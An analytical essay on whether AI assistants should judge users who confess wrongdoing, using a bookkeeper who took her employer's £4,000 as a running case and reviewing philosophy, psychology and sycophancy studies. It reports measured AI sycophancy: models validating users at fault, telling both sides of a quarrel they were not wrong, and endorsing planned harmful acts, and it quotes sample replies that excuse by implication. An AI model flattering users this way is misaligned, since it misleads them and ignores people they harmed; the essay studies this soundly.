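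The claim about responsibility is less secure than Keshet suggests. He observes that a model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep promises and justify breaking them in another, but people do this too. He also describes training as learning to predict text, with no sampling involved, which leaves out reinforcement learning, where developers have a model generate answers and reward the better ones. He could reply that a reward doesn't create a commitment either, but then the disagreement would be about what a commitment is. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* presents a dilemma in which either chatbots don't really speak or we need a broader notion of responsibility that could apply to them.

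If Keshet and Fenoglio are right, an assistant shouldn't write "I'm disappointed in you", because it has no disappointment to express. But it shouldn't write "I forgive you" either. Even "I don't blame you" is misleading, since it suggests that the assistant considered blaming the user and decided against it. People who cite this argument to keep assistants from condemning users therefore have to accept that assistants shouldn't offer these reassurances either.

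The sentence "Taking the money was wrong" makes a claim about the act, and that claim can be true whether a person or a model produced the sentence. Keshet accepts that people can assess a model's output as correct or incorrect. He compares the apparent meaning of a model's output to a thermometer reading, which is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. People can still use a thermometer to find out that they have a fever, even though it has no opinions.

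Ayad and Mitra would probably say that moral judgement isn't like temperature. They argue that it requires a person to apply values built up over a life among other people, so anyone who asks a model for a moral judgement is treating it as human, perhaps without noticing. This is a good reason for an assistant not to pose as a wise old friend, but a weaker reason for it to refuse to answer the bookkeeper. She knew that the money belonged to someone else and that he hadn't agreed to the transfer, and she can check that reasoning without trusting the assistant's values. Jason would have less to check, because a verdict on his T-shirt would depend almost entirely on somebody's sense of good manners.

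### One adviser for very many people

An AI assistant that gives verdicts too freely can affect far more people than a friend who does the same, because more than a billion people use conversational AI every month. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) worry in *LLMs as Oracles* that when many people bring similar personal questions to the same few systems, their judgements could become more alike, the companies that run the systems could gain influence over their values, and they could get less practice at making up their own minds.

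Cheng and colleagues say that someone uses a model as an oracle when she asks it for a judgement, an interpretation, a decision or a personal message. "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?" is an oracle request, but asking what might make a manager's criticism fair is not, because the user still has to reach the conclusion herself. The researchers had an AI model sort prompts in this way, and its labels on a sample agreed fairly well with those of two people.

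They analysed about 68,000 prompts from two public collections and some 140,000 messages that 52 people in the United States donated from their ChatGPT or Claude histories, going back to December 2022. In both public collections, more than 90% of the personal questions about understanding people or judging what was right were oracle requests. Users hardly ever asked for the considerations on each side.

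For the same donor, the odds that a personal question was an oracle request also rose by about 40% a year. But oracle requests did not clearly grow as a share of everything the donors typed, partly because the donors asked for less ghost-writing. The overall share didn't rise in WildChat, the larger public collection, either. Requests for a verdict became more common among WildChat's personal questions, but the trend was no longer clear when the researchers gave each user equal weight. Among the donors, the increases that stood out were in requests for decisions and interpretations. So there is reasonable evidence that regular users increasingly ask AI to settle personal questions, but only weak evidence that they increasingly ask it who was in the wrong.

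Before showing donors the analysis, the researchers asked them to rank the ways they used AI, and only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent use. As a group, they ranked asking for different perspectives second, though it came second to last in their messages. One donor wrote afterwards, "Am I taking away my own autonomy and giving it to ChatGPT?" Nineteen said they wanted to use AI less in this way, but the researchers did not later check whether they did. Twenty-five thought they used AI about the right amount overall.

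None of this shows what people do with the answers. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) comes closer. It describes real conversations, some more than 200 exchanges long, in which an assistant acted as moral arbiter over users' spending, dating, careers and substance use. Users kept asking whether they were doing the right thing, agreed with what they heard, and often adopted the assistant's standards as their own. The paper's description doesn't establish how common such conversations are, but it shows what losing one's own judgement to an assistant could look like.

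An assistant can't solve the problem just by being tougher. Cheng and colleagues examined messages from a three-week trial that randomly assigned 1,015 people to an assistant that flattered them, one that contradicted them, or a balanced one. Oracle requests, which ask the assistant for a ruling, made up 5.4% of messages to the flattering assistant, 5.5% to the contradictory one, and 4.4% to the balanced one. The differences are small, but they suggest that an assistant with a fixed slant in either direction invites more of these requests.

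The argument also applies to explanations of why a user acted, which its supporters may not want. One of the examples that Cheng and colleagues give of an oracle request is "Why do I keep procrastinating?", which closely resembles the bookkeeper's question about why she took the money. If an assistant declined to say whether she was to blame but told her that she was re-enacting her childhood, it would be deciding a more intimate question for her than the moral one it had left to her. To be consistent, it would have to suggest several explanations and let her say which fits.

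Questions can influence people too. If an assistant asks every user how the other person would see things, it promotes a particular way of thinking about right and wrong, and does so less openly than by giving an opinion. The bookkeeper can argue with an opinion that comes with reasons, but she may not notice that a question has steered her. The worry about scale is a good reason for an assistant to show its reasoning and invite her to disagree, but a weaker reason for it never to reach a conclusion.

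### What the assistant would say to the bookkeeper

A no-verdict assistant could reply: "I can think of a few possible reasons, but you'll know better than I do which is right. Were you angry with him, or was it mostly about the rent? I've only heard your side. If your employer were telling me about this, where would he start? Does he know the money is gone, and might he suspect anyone?"

The assistant might then ask whether anyone at the firm had said something that made the bookkeeper think the money was hers. Cheng and colleagues note that language models rarely ask clarifying questions where a person would, so this would improve on much of their current behaviour. The questions would let a bookkeeper who had misunderstood her manager say so. The assistant would also consider the employer's part, as it would under the no-blame view.

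Users might not mind getting fewer ready-made answers as much as developers fear. Cheng and colleagues trained small models to give fewer of them and had 198 people compare the new replies with the originals. People chose the new reply 46% of the time when asked for their immediate preference, and 53% of the time when asked which would help them develop their own interpretation. The 53% figure isn't clearly different from chance.

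But she may then ask, "So was it wrong?" She has already said that she knew whose money it was, that nobody threatened her and that nobody mentioned a bonus. "Only you can decide that" would be untrue, because her employer will also form a view and a court might. She could also take that reply as approval. Hearing her employer's side is unlikely to change the answer, and the assistant doesn't need any right to blame her to give it. It could say, "From what you've told me, yes. I can't tell you how much he should hold it against you or whether he should forgive you, because I haven't heard from him, and that's up to him anyway."

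Refusing to answer would be worst for the bookkeeper who reasonably believed the money was a bonus but calls herself a thief, because careful questions might only lead her to accuse herself more thoroughly. If she has described what her manager said and still can't see that it matters, the assistant should tell her that it does.

Jason probably doesn't need a verdict. His sister-in-law can explain why the T-shirt bothered her, and citing a chatbot's opinion that he was in the right would be unhelpful at the next birthday party.

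## Whether explaining a wrong excuses it

An assistant that leaves the question of fault to the bookkeeper can still explain why she took the £4,000, and she may hear the explanation as a judgment on her guilt. Supporters of the three views disagree about how serious this risk is. Those who hold the assessment view expect her to assume she is excused if the assistant doesn't mention blame, while those who hold the other two assume that an assistant can discuss causes without clearing her. So it matters both whether explaining an act excuses it and whether people react as if it did.

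### Why a cause is not an excuse

Strawson thought that nobody gives up resentment merely because behaviour has causes, and there is a logical reason not to. Everything people do has causes, so if having a cause were enough to excuse a wrong, every wrong would be excused. An excuse must therefore depend on something that only some wrongs have.

Jones uses malice to make the same point. We can explain someone's action by saying that he wanted to cause harm and knew what he was doing. If a man deletes a colleague's presentation because he wants to see her humiliated, his motive explains the deletion quite well, but it doesn't make us think better of him.

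The proverb that to understand all is to forgive all must therefore be false if it means that understanding a wrong logically entails forgiving it. Jones traces its exact wording to Tolstoy's *War and Peace*, but Madame de Staël had earlier written, more mildly, that understanding everything makes one very indulgent. Her claim is about how understanding affects people, and it is much more plausible. Jones defends a similar one, that we tend to condemn a wrong less as we understand it better.

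Scholars who study atrocities have argued for decades about whether explaining a wrong excuses it. Primo Levi, who survived Auschwitz, thought that nobody should try to understand what happened there, because "to understand is almost to justify". Christopher Browning, a historian of the Holocaust, replies to such worries that "explaining is not excusing; understanding is not forgiving". In *Excuse and justification*, Pleasants (2021) thinks Levi is wrong, because one can explain a crime without excusing anyone. But Pleasants also thinks Browning's denial leaves open whether an explanation gives us reasons to excuse people, and whether it makes us more lenient even when it doesn't.

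Pleasants argues that an explanation gives us a reason to excuse someone if it shows that she would have found it hard to act otherwise, or that she could hardly have known she was doing wrong. His main example is the German policemen who massacred Jewish civilians in Poland in 1942 and 1943. Browning argued that most of them killed reluctantly, under strong social pressure, although they knew they could refuse without official punishment. Daniel Goldhagen studied the same men and argued that they killed willingly because they believed it was right. Any excuse must rest on how hard it was to refuse if Browning is right, and on whether the men could have known that the killing was wrong if Goldhagen is.

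Neither historian excuses the policemen, and Pleasants doesn't say anyone should. However, Browning concedes that in their situation "I could have been either a killer or an evader". Pleasants suggests that this admission is some reason to consider a partial excuse. The explanation provides evidence, but someone still has to judge how much that evidence counts toward an excuse.

The bookkeeper's theft is trivial by comparison, but the same test explains why her sleeplessness mitigates it and her resentment of her father doesn't. An explanation can also make her more blameworthy. If she moved the money in March because she knew the auditors came in February, that explains the date and suggests that she planned the theft.

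Pleasants adds that social science can show how much pressure people were under, but not that they had no alternative. An assistant that says "with your history, this was bound to happen" claims more than psychology can show.

### Judging other people after explaining what they did

People may not separate explanation from excuse as neatly as philosophers do. In 1999, the social psychologist Arthur Miller and his colleagues Gordon and Buddie published what Pleasants considers the leading experiments on this question. They asked some participants to explain a harmful act before judging the person who did it, and others to judge first. Those who explained first judged the wrongdoer more leniently.

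Other participants read an explanation, supposedly written by a psychologist, that cited either the wrongdoer's situation or his personality. Those who read about his situation were more inclined to think the psychologist was letting him off, but they did not become more lenient themselves.

Pleasants suspects that working out an explanation softens people in a way that reading one doesn't. He adds that a few minutes is too short to absorb a theory. Some students on his course about the Holocaust seem to become more forgiving as they learn how situations affect behaviour, though he calls this an impression.

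If he is right about the effort, the no-verdict view has an unexpected problem, because its assistant uses questions to help the bookkeeper work out for herself why she took the money, and this might make her more lenient towards herself than reading a paragraph of psychology would. The experiment also gives an assistant some reason to establish what she did before exploring why. The experiment is weak evidence for both points, because the participants were judging other people. Leniency is also not always a mistake, since the participants who explained first may have noticed real mitigation that the others missed.

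Whether readers suspect someone who explains wrongdoing of taking the wrongdoer's side seems to depend partly on culture. Tang (2012), in *How People React To Social Psychological Accounts of Wrongdoing*, gave American and Chinese participants descriptions of research that traced wrongdoing either to situations or to personality. The Americans thought that psychologists who cited the situation were exonerating the wrongdoer. The Chinese participants saw no difference between the psychologists' view of the wrongdoer's responsibility and their own. So an assistant that explains an American user's wrongdoing by the pressure she was under may seem to be excusing her, even if it says nothing about blame.

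### Brains, genes and childhoods

The kind of cause also affects how much people excuse behaviour. In *Explaining Away Responsibility*, Monterosso, Royzman and Schwartz (2005) gave college students and suburban residents short descriptions of undesirable behaviour and its causes. Some causes were physiological, such as a chemical imbalance, and others were experiences, such as abusive parents. When the cause was physiological, participants excused the person more. They were more likely to call the behaviour "automatic" and less likely to think that willpower or character had anything to do with it.

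The researchers also varied how consistently the cause led to the behaviour, and whether people affected by it could be deterred. These facts had smaller effects on blame, although they seem to be better evidence of how hard the behaviour was to avoid. If nearly everyone with a certain imbalance steals, and no threat stops them, that suggests they have little control. Describing the cause as "chemical" doesn't show this, because a calm decision to commit fraud also involves brain chemistry.

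This is another reason not to tell the bookkeeper about her nervous system. "Your stress hormones were high" and "you were frightened about the rent" may describe the same afternoon, but the first is more likely to sound like an excuse. *Unable or Unwilling to Exercise Self-control?* also cites research showing that people find psychological explanations more convincing when they include irrelevant neuroscience.

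Judges ought to be harder to sway, since weighing pleas is their job. In *The double-edged sword*, Aspinwall, Brown and Tabery (2012) gave 181 American state trial judges a hypothetical case, based on a real one, in which a psychiatrist testified that a man who had committed aggravated battery was a psychopath. Half the judges also read that a variant of the MAOA gene had contributed to his psychopathy. In some versions of the case the defence presented the testimony, and in others the prosecution did.

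The judges generally treated psychopathy as a reason for a heavier sentence, but less so when they had read the genetic explanation. The average sentence was 12.83 years with that explanation and 13.93 without it, a difference of about 8%. Time's *My Brain Made Me Do It* reports that the judges still considered the man morally and legally responsible.

It is hard to know how far this result generalises. *Neuroscientific and Genetic Evidence in Criminal Cases* (Guillen Gonzalez, Bittlinger and colleagues, 2019) summarises two legal theorists' objections. Every judge read that the man was a psychopath, so the study could not measure the effect of the diagnosis itself. The researchers also told the judges that treatment did not work on adult psychopaths, which may have encouraged them to think about how dangerous he would remain.

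When another team repeated the experiment in Germany, the genetic evidence lowered judges' estimates of the man's legal responsibility but left the average prison term unchanged. When the prosecution presented the evidence, the share of judges who committed him to a forensic psychiatric hospital also rose from 6% to 23%. Guillen Gonzalez and colleagues then gave 317 German law students a manslaughter case involving an offender with psychopathy. The case attributed his psychopathy to a brain injury, attributed it to the MAOA gene, or gave no biological explanation. Students who read no biological explanation rated him more legally responsible than the others did, but the sentences did not differ significantly.

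Other experiments have found no effect on punishment. *Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom* lists a study with 825 participants in which expert testimony based on brain scans did not change how often they chose a death sentence for murder. According to *Reconciling the opposing effects of neurobiological evidence on criminal sentencing judgments*, a meta-analysis of four experiments found that neurobiological evidence had no effect on guilty verdicts.

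These studies suggest that biological explanations often lower people's ratings of responsibility but have a small and unreliable effect on punishment. That counts against any simple claim that explaining a wrong excuses it. But a person sentencing a violent stranger has reasons to stay strict, such as protecting the public. A woman wondering how badly to feel about her employer's £4,000 may have no comparable reason to be strict with herself.

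### Explaining one's own wrong

Cruz and Mata (2024), in *Self-serving beliefs about science*, come closer to the bookkeeper's position because they asked people about their own bad behaviour. They first had 124 Portuguese psychology students describe a good deed and a bad one and rate how well science could explain each. Students who described their own behaviour thought science could explain the bad deed better than the good one (7.08 to 6.31 on a nine-point scale). Students who described an acquaintance's behaviour saw little difference.

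In the next two studies, British and American adults described something immoral they had done recently. Some then imagined that scientists had found a reasonable explanation for it, and the rest imagined that they had failed to find one. People who imagined an explanation expected to feel less guilty, averaging 4.24 on a nine-point scale compared with 5.45 in the first of these studies (89 people), and 3.70 compared with 5.04 in the second (91 people). They also attributed the act more to outside causes and thought they had less control over it, although the difference in control was statistically significant only in the second study, and only barely.

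The participants never learned what the explanation was. It could have been exhaustion or greed, so they couldn't tell from it whether they had been able to act differently. They seem to have made the mistake of treating the mere existence of a cause as a reason to feel less guilty.

There are other ways to read the result. The comparison group imagined that science couldn't explain what they had done, an unsettling thought that may have made them feel guiltier. The questions also began by asking what it would mean if there were a scientific explanation, which invites people to draw a conclusion. And people can feel less guilty and still accept that they were wrong.

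Cruz and Mata suspect that an explanation from someone else is more persuasive than one we invent ourselves, because it seems impartial and may carry an expert's authority. This seems to conflict with Miller's finding that reading a psychologist's explanation did not change people's own judgements, but his readers had no particular reason to want the wrongdoer cleared. In *Stepping into Perpetrators' Shoes*, people who identified strongly with a group were especially likely to take the perspective of its wrongdoers, and so to think their crimes less deserving of punishment. A user reading about her own wrongdoing is likely to have at least as strong a motive to excuse it, and an assistant can give her an explanation that sounds both expert and impartial.

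Feeling less guilty might help the bookkeeper if she is too ashamed to speak to anyone, but it might also remove her reason for telling her employer. Among the jail inmates Tangney and colleagues followed, those prone to guilt were less likely to reoffend. Cruz and Mata did not measure what people did afterwards, so their studies can't show which effect is stronger. Experiments with chatbots' actual replies are better evidence on that.

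### How wording can clear someone without stating an excuse

An assistant can suggest that the user is not to blame without saying anything false. Calling the act "understandable" is probably the most common way to do this. The word can mean that we can see how something came about, or that it was a reasonable thing to do. If the assistant tells a bookkeeper "It's understandable that you took the money", the bookkeeper can hear that taking it was reasonable, and the assistant could later insist it meant only that it could see how this came about. "That makes sense" and "anyone would struggle" are ambiguous in the same way.

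It helps to call the feeling "understandable" instead of the act. An assistant that says "It's understandable that you panicked about the rent" takes no position on the transfer. But that advantage is lost if the assistant then says that panic made her do it.

An assistant that says "You did what you had to do" goes further, because it is claiming that the act was necessary. Pleasants finds a similar slip in the sociologist Kingsley Davis, who explained economic inequality by arguing that every society needs it and then denied that he was justifying it. Pleasants calls the denial naive or disingenuous, since showing that something is necessary for a decent life already justifies it. Telling the bookkeeper that she had to take the money also offers her a justification, and being behind on rent doesn't justify taking it.

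A sentence can also describe an act without mentioning the person who did it. In *How much for a transitive?* (Fausey and Boroditsky, 2010), 236 Stanford students read about Mrs Smith, who accidentally started a fire in a restaurant. In one version she "toppled the candle", and in the other "the candle toppled". The rest of the wording differed in the same way, but the events and outcome were the same. Students who read the first version rated her blame at 4.83 out of 7, compared with 4.01 for the second, and wanted her to pay $247 more towards the $1,500 of damage.

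In a second experiment, 179 students were also told that an independent panel had found her slightly, moderately or almost completely to blame. The students asked for more money when the panel blamed her more, but the wording still made a difference of $153. In a third, 589 people judged the 2004 Super Bowl performance in which Justin Timberlake exposed Janet Jackson's breast. Those who read that he "tore part of the bodice" proposed fining him 53% more on average than those who read that "part of the bodice tore". The effect did not clearly differ between people who watched the video and people who only read about it.

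*Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame* (Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić, 2022) repeated the two restaurant experiments. The results held up in a large sample of Americans reading in English. Among Croatian students reading in Croatian, the wording had a smaller effect on blame and no effect on how much money they thought Mrs Smith should pay. An assistant that writes in many languages can't assume the effect is the same in all of them.

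The words people choose are also linked to blame. In *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?*, participants watched an event and described it. Those who named somebody as doing it tended to hold that person liable for more money. In *Assessing Cognitive Linguistic Influences in the Assignment of Blame*, Zhou, Smith and Lee (2021) studied more than 22,000 online accounts of social conflicts and found that narrators' use of the passive voice about themselves varied with whether readers blamed them. These are correlations, and people may write differently when they are at fault.

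Fausey and Boroditsky compared descriptions that included the person who acted with descriptions that left that person out, not active sentences with passive ones. "The candle toppled" is active, but it leaves out whoever toppled the candle. An assistant could avoid every passive verb and still tell the bookkeeper that "things got out of hand" or that "the money ended up in your account". It could also make something else the actor, as in "exhaustion took over".

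Naming the person isn't always fairer, however. Mrs Smith's fire was an accident in both versions, and students who read the first learned nothing more about how careless she was. If the bookkeeper thought the money was a bonus, "you took £4,000 from your employer" suggests a theft that never happened, and "the payment went to you by mistake" may be more accurate. In the version where she hadn't slept, she did decide to take the money, so the assistant should say that she took it.

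Finally, an assistant can mislead by what it leaves out. If a doctor explains what caused a lump and says nothing about treatment, the patient will reasonably assume that it doesn't need any. Similarly, if an assistant gives the bookkeeper four causes and stops there, she may assume it thinks they excuse what she did. Miller's readers and Tang's American participants drew this kind of conclusion about psychologists who had only offered explanations.

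This makes it difficult for supporters of the no-verdict view to stay neutral. They can't just say nothing about fault, and would have to say openly that the question of fault is still open, for instance by asking what she thinks she owes her employer.

After sympathizing with her, the assistant would do better to say what her tiredness does and doesn't change than to add "but that doesn't excuse it." That phrase doesn't mention the employer or anything she could do, and it can be unfair because it dismisses her plea without weighing it.

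### Three replies to the sleepless bookkeeper

Suppose she writes that she had hardly slept for weeks and was behind on the rent, that she knew the £4,000 belonged to the firm, and that nobody has noticed yet. She wants to know why she did it. An assistant that gives only causes might answer:

> "When you've gone without sleep for weeks, your brain starts treating every bill as an emergency. The arrears kept you in that state, and the firm's account was the quickest way out. It makes complete sense that you used it."

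The opening sentence puts responsibility for the reaction on her brain, though the assistant knows nothing about her brain. The middle one gives a real cause, but calling the account "the nearest way out" hides the alternatives, such as asking for an advance on her wages. The last sentence is true in the sense that we can see how the theft came about, but it could also mean that the theft was reasonable, which is false. The sentences never mention the employer, and although none of them says that she couldn't help it, she could easily conclude that from them.

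A better reply gives the same causes and then continues.

| Sentence | What it does |
| --- | --- |
| "You'd hardly slept and you were behind on the rent, so it's no surprise you were desperate for money." | Gives the causes, and applies "no surprise" to the desperation and not to the theft |
| "Being that tired probably made it harder to stop yourself." | States the mitigation, with "probably" because the assistant is guessing |
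| "You still knew it was the firm's money when you moved it, and that was wrong." | Names the wrong, with her as the person who did it |
| "Your employer is £4,000 short, and when he notices he may suspect somebody else." | Brings in the employer, and a colleague who could suffer |
| "I think you should tell him before he finds out, and offer a date for paying it back." | Gives the next step |
| "He could go to the police, so get legal advice first if you can do it this week." | Warns her of a risk without giving her a reason to delay |

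This reply is about twice as long as the other one, but only one of its sentences says that she did wrong. Someone who holds the no-blame view could accept all of it, since it isn't hostile. A supporter of the no-verdict view would probably replace "and that was wrong" with a question, such as "How do you think he'd describe that?" The question seems unnecessarily coy given what she has already admitted, but the reply would still do more than explain why she did it.

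An assistant that only condemned her could write:

> "You stole £4,000 from someone who trusted you. Plenty of people are tired and short of money, and they don't steal. You should be ashamed of yourself."

The opening sentence is accurate and states the wrong more clearly than anything in the causes-only reply. The second is also true but doesn't answer a plea of mitigation. The last is about her character rather than what she did, and it gives her no way to address either. The reply also ignores her question. If she still doesn't know why she took the money, she will be less prepared the next time the rent is late and she has access to the account.

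### When the fuller reply says too much

If the bookkeeper adds that her children would be better off without her, the assistant should leave the £4,000 for later and ask her directly whether she is thinking of killing herself. It should also help her reach someone who can be with her. Even an accurate sentence about her employer's loss could do harm at that moment. The same applies if she is in danger from another person, such as a partner who takes her wages and will be violent if she can't pay the rent.

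Someone who has slept two hours a night for a week and feels full of energy may be having a manic episode, in which people sometimes spend or take money recklessly. The assistant should encourage her to see a doctor urgently. It should not tell her she simply made a bad decision, because it doesn't yet know whether she was responsible at the time.

The fuller reply is also unnecessary for a user who has already said everything in it. Suppose she writes, "I stole it, I'm telling him on Monday, and I've got £2,500 of it to give back. I just want to understand why, so I never do it again." Telling her that the theft was wrong and that her employer is out of pocket would suggest that the assistant hadn't read her message. The assistant can go straight to the sleep and the rent, and help her plan what to do the next time both are a problem at once.

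A reply that gives only causes is much less risky here, because she has just called it stealing herself, and an assistant that doesn't repeat the word won't seem to disagree. The assistant could still undermine her admission by telling her that she is being too hard on herself or that nobody could have coped. If she later writes that perhaps her employer needn't know after all, the assistant should bring him up again.

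## What developers ask for, and how often models side with users at fault

How a company trains its model largely determines whether the sleepless bookkeeper gets a list of causes, a fuller answer or a scolding. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's rules against flattery are fairly clear. But when researchers tested models from several companies, most of the models often sided with users whom other people had judged in the wrong.

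### The written rules

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Those instructions probably don't cover a user who admits to taking £4,000 and asks why she did it.

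The Spec defines honesty as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. The model should also approach questions objectively. Users can ask it to take a particular side, but Newsroom America reports that it should not assume they want this based only on what it thinks they would like to hear. These passages favour the assessment view. If the bookkeeper writes that the arrears left her no choice, the assistant shouldn't agree just because she is upset and hopes it will. She can still ask it to draft the strongest plea in mitigation for a lawyer to review, because then she has asked for one side and knows she is getting it.

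The passages on human agency seem to favour the no-verdict view. OpenAI wants its models to strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A longer passage on this, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), warns against a model that aims only at immediate approval and against one that privately decides what someone "really" wants. OpenAI's example is a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility and help her reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what she will decide as a decision she has already made.

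In the bookkeeper's case, this means the assistant may ask how she would feel if an auditor found the false entry first, but may not email her employer on the assumption that she will one day be glad it did. The passage is about who decides what she does next. Telling her the transfer was wrong leaves that decision with her, so the passage supports the no-verdict view less than it first appears to.

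Earlier versions of OpenAI's Model Spec had a similar emphasis. When announcing one of them, OpenAI said it wanted models to "empower users to make their own best decisions" and to avoid steering them with an agenda. The October 2025 version cited avoiding paternalism as a reason to let users override most rules (OpenAI, 2025). That reason concerns who controls the assistant, so it is hard to read as a ban on moral opinions, though it does count against an unrequested lecture on theft.

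Care is the value closest to the no-blame view, though supporters of the other two views could also accept it. OpenAI describes care partly as attending to the circumstances of the people affected by what the model does. When the assistant helps the bookkeeper decide whether to confess, those people include her employer and any colleague he might suspect, so a reply that discusses only her stress would be hard to reconcile with that description.

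OpenAI also retired most of its detailed guidance on style, and the model's style should now adapt to what people prefer. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI removed "kindness" and a section on loving humanity too, and objects that these were never merely matters of style. He has a point when a user is at fault, because warm wording can also excuse what they did. A model that adjusts its warmth to suit the user may therefore change its judgement without anyone asking it to.

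His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about difficult cases. The bookkeeper's case is difficult because she asked why she took the money, not whether it was wrong. An assistant may seem to be imposing its view if it tells her whether it was wrong anyway, but may let her believe something false if it doesn't. A list of five values isn't enough to determine how to weigh those risks.

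Anthropic's equivalent document is Claude's constitution. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules about how to act, and thinks the October revision may have widened the difference. Describing a character has some advantages here, since it is hard to write a rule for how to balance sympathy and candour. But it doesn't settle which of the three views is right, because a person of good character might tell the bookkeeper that she did wrong, help her without reproaching her, or ask her what she thinks she owes.

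Publishing a rule also doesn't guarantee that a model follows it. OpenAI has admitted that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's own tests of how closely its models follow the Spec. Academic researchers have concentrated more narrowly on how often models take the user's side.

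### Flattery as saving face

The sociologist Erving Goffman used "face" to mean the value people get from their image of themselves, which others can protect or threaten in conversation. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to define social sycophancy as preserving a user's face excessively. A model can preserve face by affirming the user or by avoiding anything that would challenge her. An assistant could therefore be sycophantic without complimenting the user, for example by listing four causes of her theft from her employer and never mentioning the employer.

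The researchers measured four kinds of sycophancy.

| Kind | What the model does | What it might tell the bookkeeper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Validation | Affirms her feelings and perspective | "You're right to feel overwhelmed" |
| Indirectness | Hedges instead of giving clear guidance | "You might want to think about your options" |
| Framing | Accepts a doubtful assumption | "Since you had no choice, be gentle with yourself" |
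| Moral | Sides with whichever party is asking | "You weren't in the wrong", and the same to her employer |

For the first three kinds, a model's score is the percentage of its replies that show the behaviour minus the percentage of human replies that do, so a score of zero means the model does it as often as people. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, labelled the replies. Three human experts labelled 450 of them as a check, and GPT-4o agreed with the experts' majority label at least 83% of the time on every measure.

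The team tested 11 models on 3,027 requests for advice and on 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's consensus was that every one of these posters was in the wrong. Across both collections, the models preserved users' face 45 percentage points more than people did.

In the advice requests, models validated the user in 72% of replies, compared with 22% for people. The models avoided direct guidance in 84% of replies, compared with 21% for people, and accepted the user's framing in 88%, compared with 60%. The gaps were about as large when the user was at fault: 50 percentage points for validation, 57 for avoiding direct guidance and 34 for accepting the framing. The researchers also gave the models 3,777 statements containing unsupported assumptions, such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me". The models left the assumption unchallenged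 86% of the time.

People on the internet may not set the right standard. Strangers on a forum can be blunt, and a friend or a doctor would probably validate someone's feelings in more than 22% of replies. *ELEPHANT* acknowledges that Reddit verdicts reflect Western and especially American norms, and that nobody has established what an ideal model would do. A large gap therefore shows that models behave differently from these commenters, but doesn't by itself show that the models are worse.

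The fourth measure avoids much of this problem. The researchers took 1,591 posts whose writers the forum had judged not at fault, and had GPT-4o rewrite each one from the other person's side. They then asked each model for a one-word verdict on each version. On average, models told both people they were not in the wrong in 48% of cases. A model that only disagreed with Reddit's values would have sided with the same person each time, so a good part of this 48% must come from agreeing with whoever is speaking.

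Some of it may be more reasonable than that. The models could only answer that the writer was or wasn't in the wrong, so they couldn't say that the quarrel was nobody's fault. The rewritten post might also have given the second person an excuse that the first person had left out. If the bookkeeper's employer said that £4,000 was missing, and the bookkeeper said that a manager had called it her bonus, an assistant could fairly tell each of them that they had done nothing to be ashamed of.

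Models also validated both people in 60% of the pairs. This isn't inconsistent, because both people in a quarrel can be hurt, and an assistant can tell each of them that the hurt makes sense without saying who caused it.

Individual models varied widely around these averages. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash validated users at fault about as often as people did and accepted their framing 21 percentage points less often. Gemini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cleared both parties in 15% of conflicts, while Meta's smallest Llama model did so in 68%. Larger models were not consistently better. A model that avoids flattering users about facts may still flatter them about their conduct. An earlier study had found GPT-4o less sycophantic than Gemini when users stated explicit beliefs, but here Gemini was less sycophantic.

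### Affirming what the user did

Validating a feeling is different from approving an act. Much of the same team measured approval directly in the first study of *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026). Cheng, Lee and colleagues calculated how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or proposed to do. The models again included GPT-4o and models from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral.

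On the general advice requests, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time and the models' rate was 48% higher. This appears to mean 48 percentage points, which would put the models at about 87%, because the paper's chart shows each model's difference from the human figure. A 48% relative increase would put them at only 58%. Endorsing someone's action is often right when they ask whether to join a parents' group or change jobs, so this result mainly shows how readily models approve in general.

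In the second collection, the 2,000 Reddit posts, models affirmed the user's action in 51% of cases, compared with 0% for people. The human figure is 0% because the researchers chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, though individual commenters may have defended some of them. The forum's members, like an assistant, hear only one side of the story, so their verdicts could also be mistaken. Even so, 51% is high for posts that a community had condemned, and random disagreement about manners seems unlikely to explain all of it.

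The third collection contained 6,560 statements about harmful acts, and models endorsed 47% of them. The statements covered 20 categories, such as deception, irresponsibility and harm to relationships. One writer considers lying about when they sent some documents, and another considers copying a former supervisor's signature onto some work.

Cheng and colleagues calculated that 47% only from replies that explicitly affirmed the action or explicitly declined to. For the typical model, that was about 1,430 replies to the 6,560 harmful statements. So a typical model explicitly endorsed perhaps one in ten of all the statements and took no explicit position on most of them. The same rule left about 885 of the 3,027 replies to the advice requests.

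Neither way of counting is obviously better. If someone announces a plan to forge a signature and the assistant replies with general remarks about workplace stress, it hasn't endorsed the plan, but it hasn't done what it should either. Leaving such replies out makes models look more approving than they are, but counting them as harmless would overstate how careful they are.

Many of the harmful statements are also about things the user hasn't done yet. The person with the supervisor's signature hasn't copied it, so an assistant that approves is giving permission rather than excusing a past wrong. That is a worse mistake than being too lenient about something already done. Because so many of the statements are about future acts, the 47% is weak evidence of how a model would treat someone who confesses.

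### Whether the measures can tell an excuse from a justification

None of these measures was built to separate the kinds of plea, and they can't do it reliably. Suppose an assistant tells the bookkeeper who misunderstood her manager, "It wasn't your fault, but the money still isn't yours." The reply accepts her excuse without approving the transfer. Someone scoring it for endorsement with a single yes-or-no label could mark it as not affirming her action, because the money has to go back, or as affirming her, because it clears her of blame.

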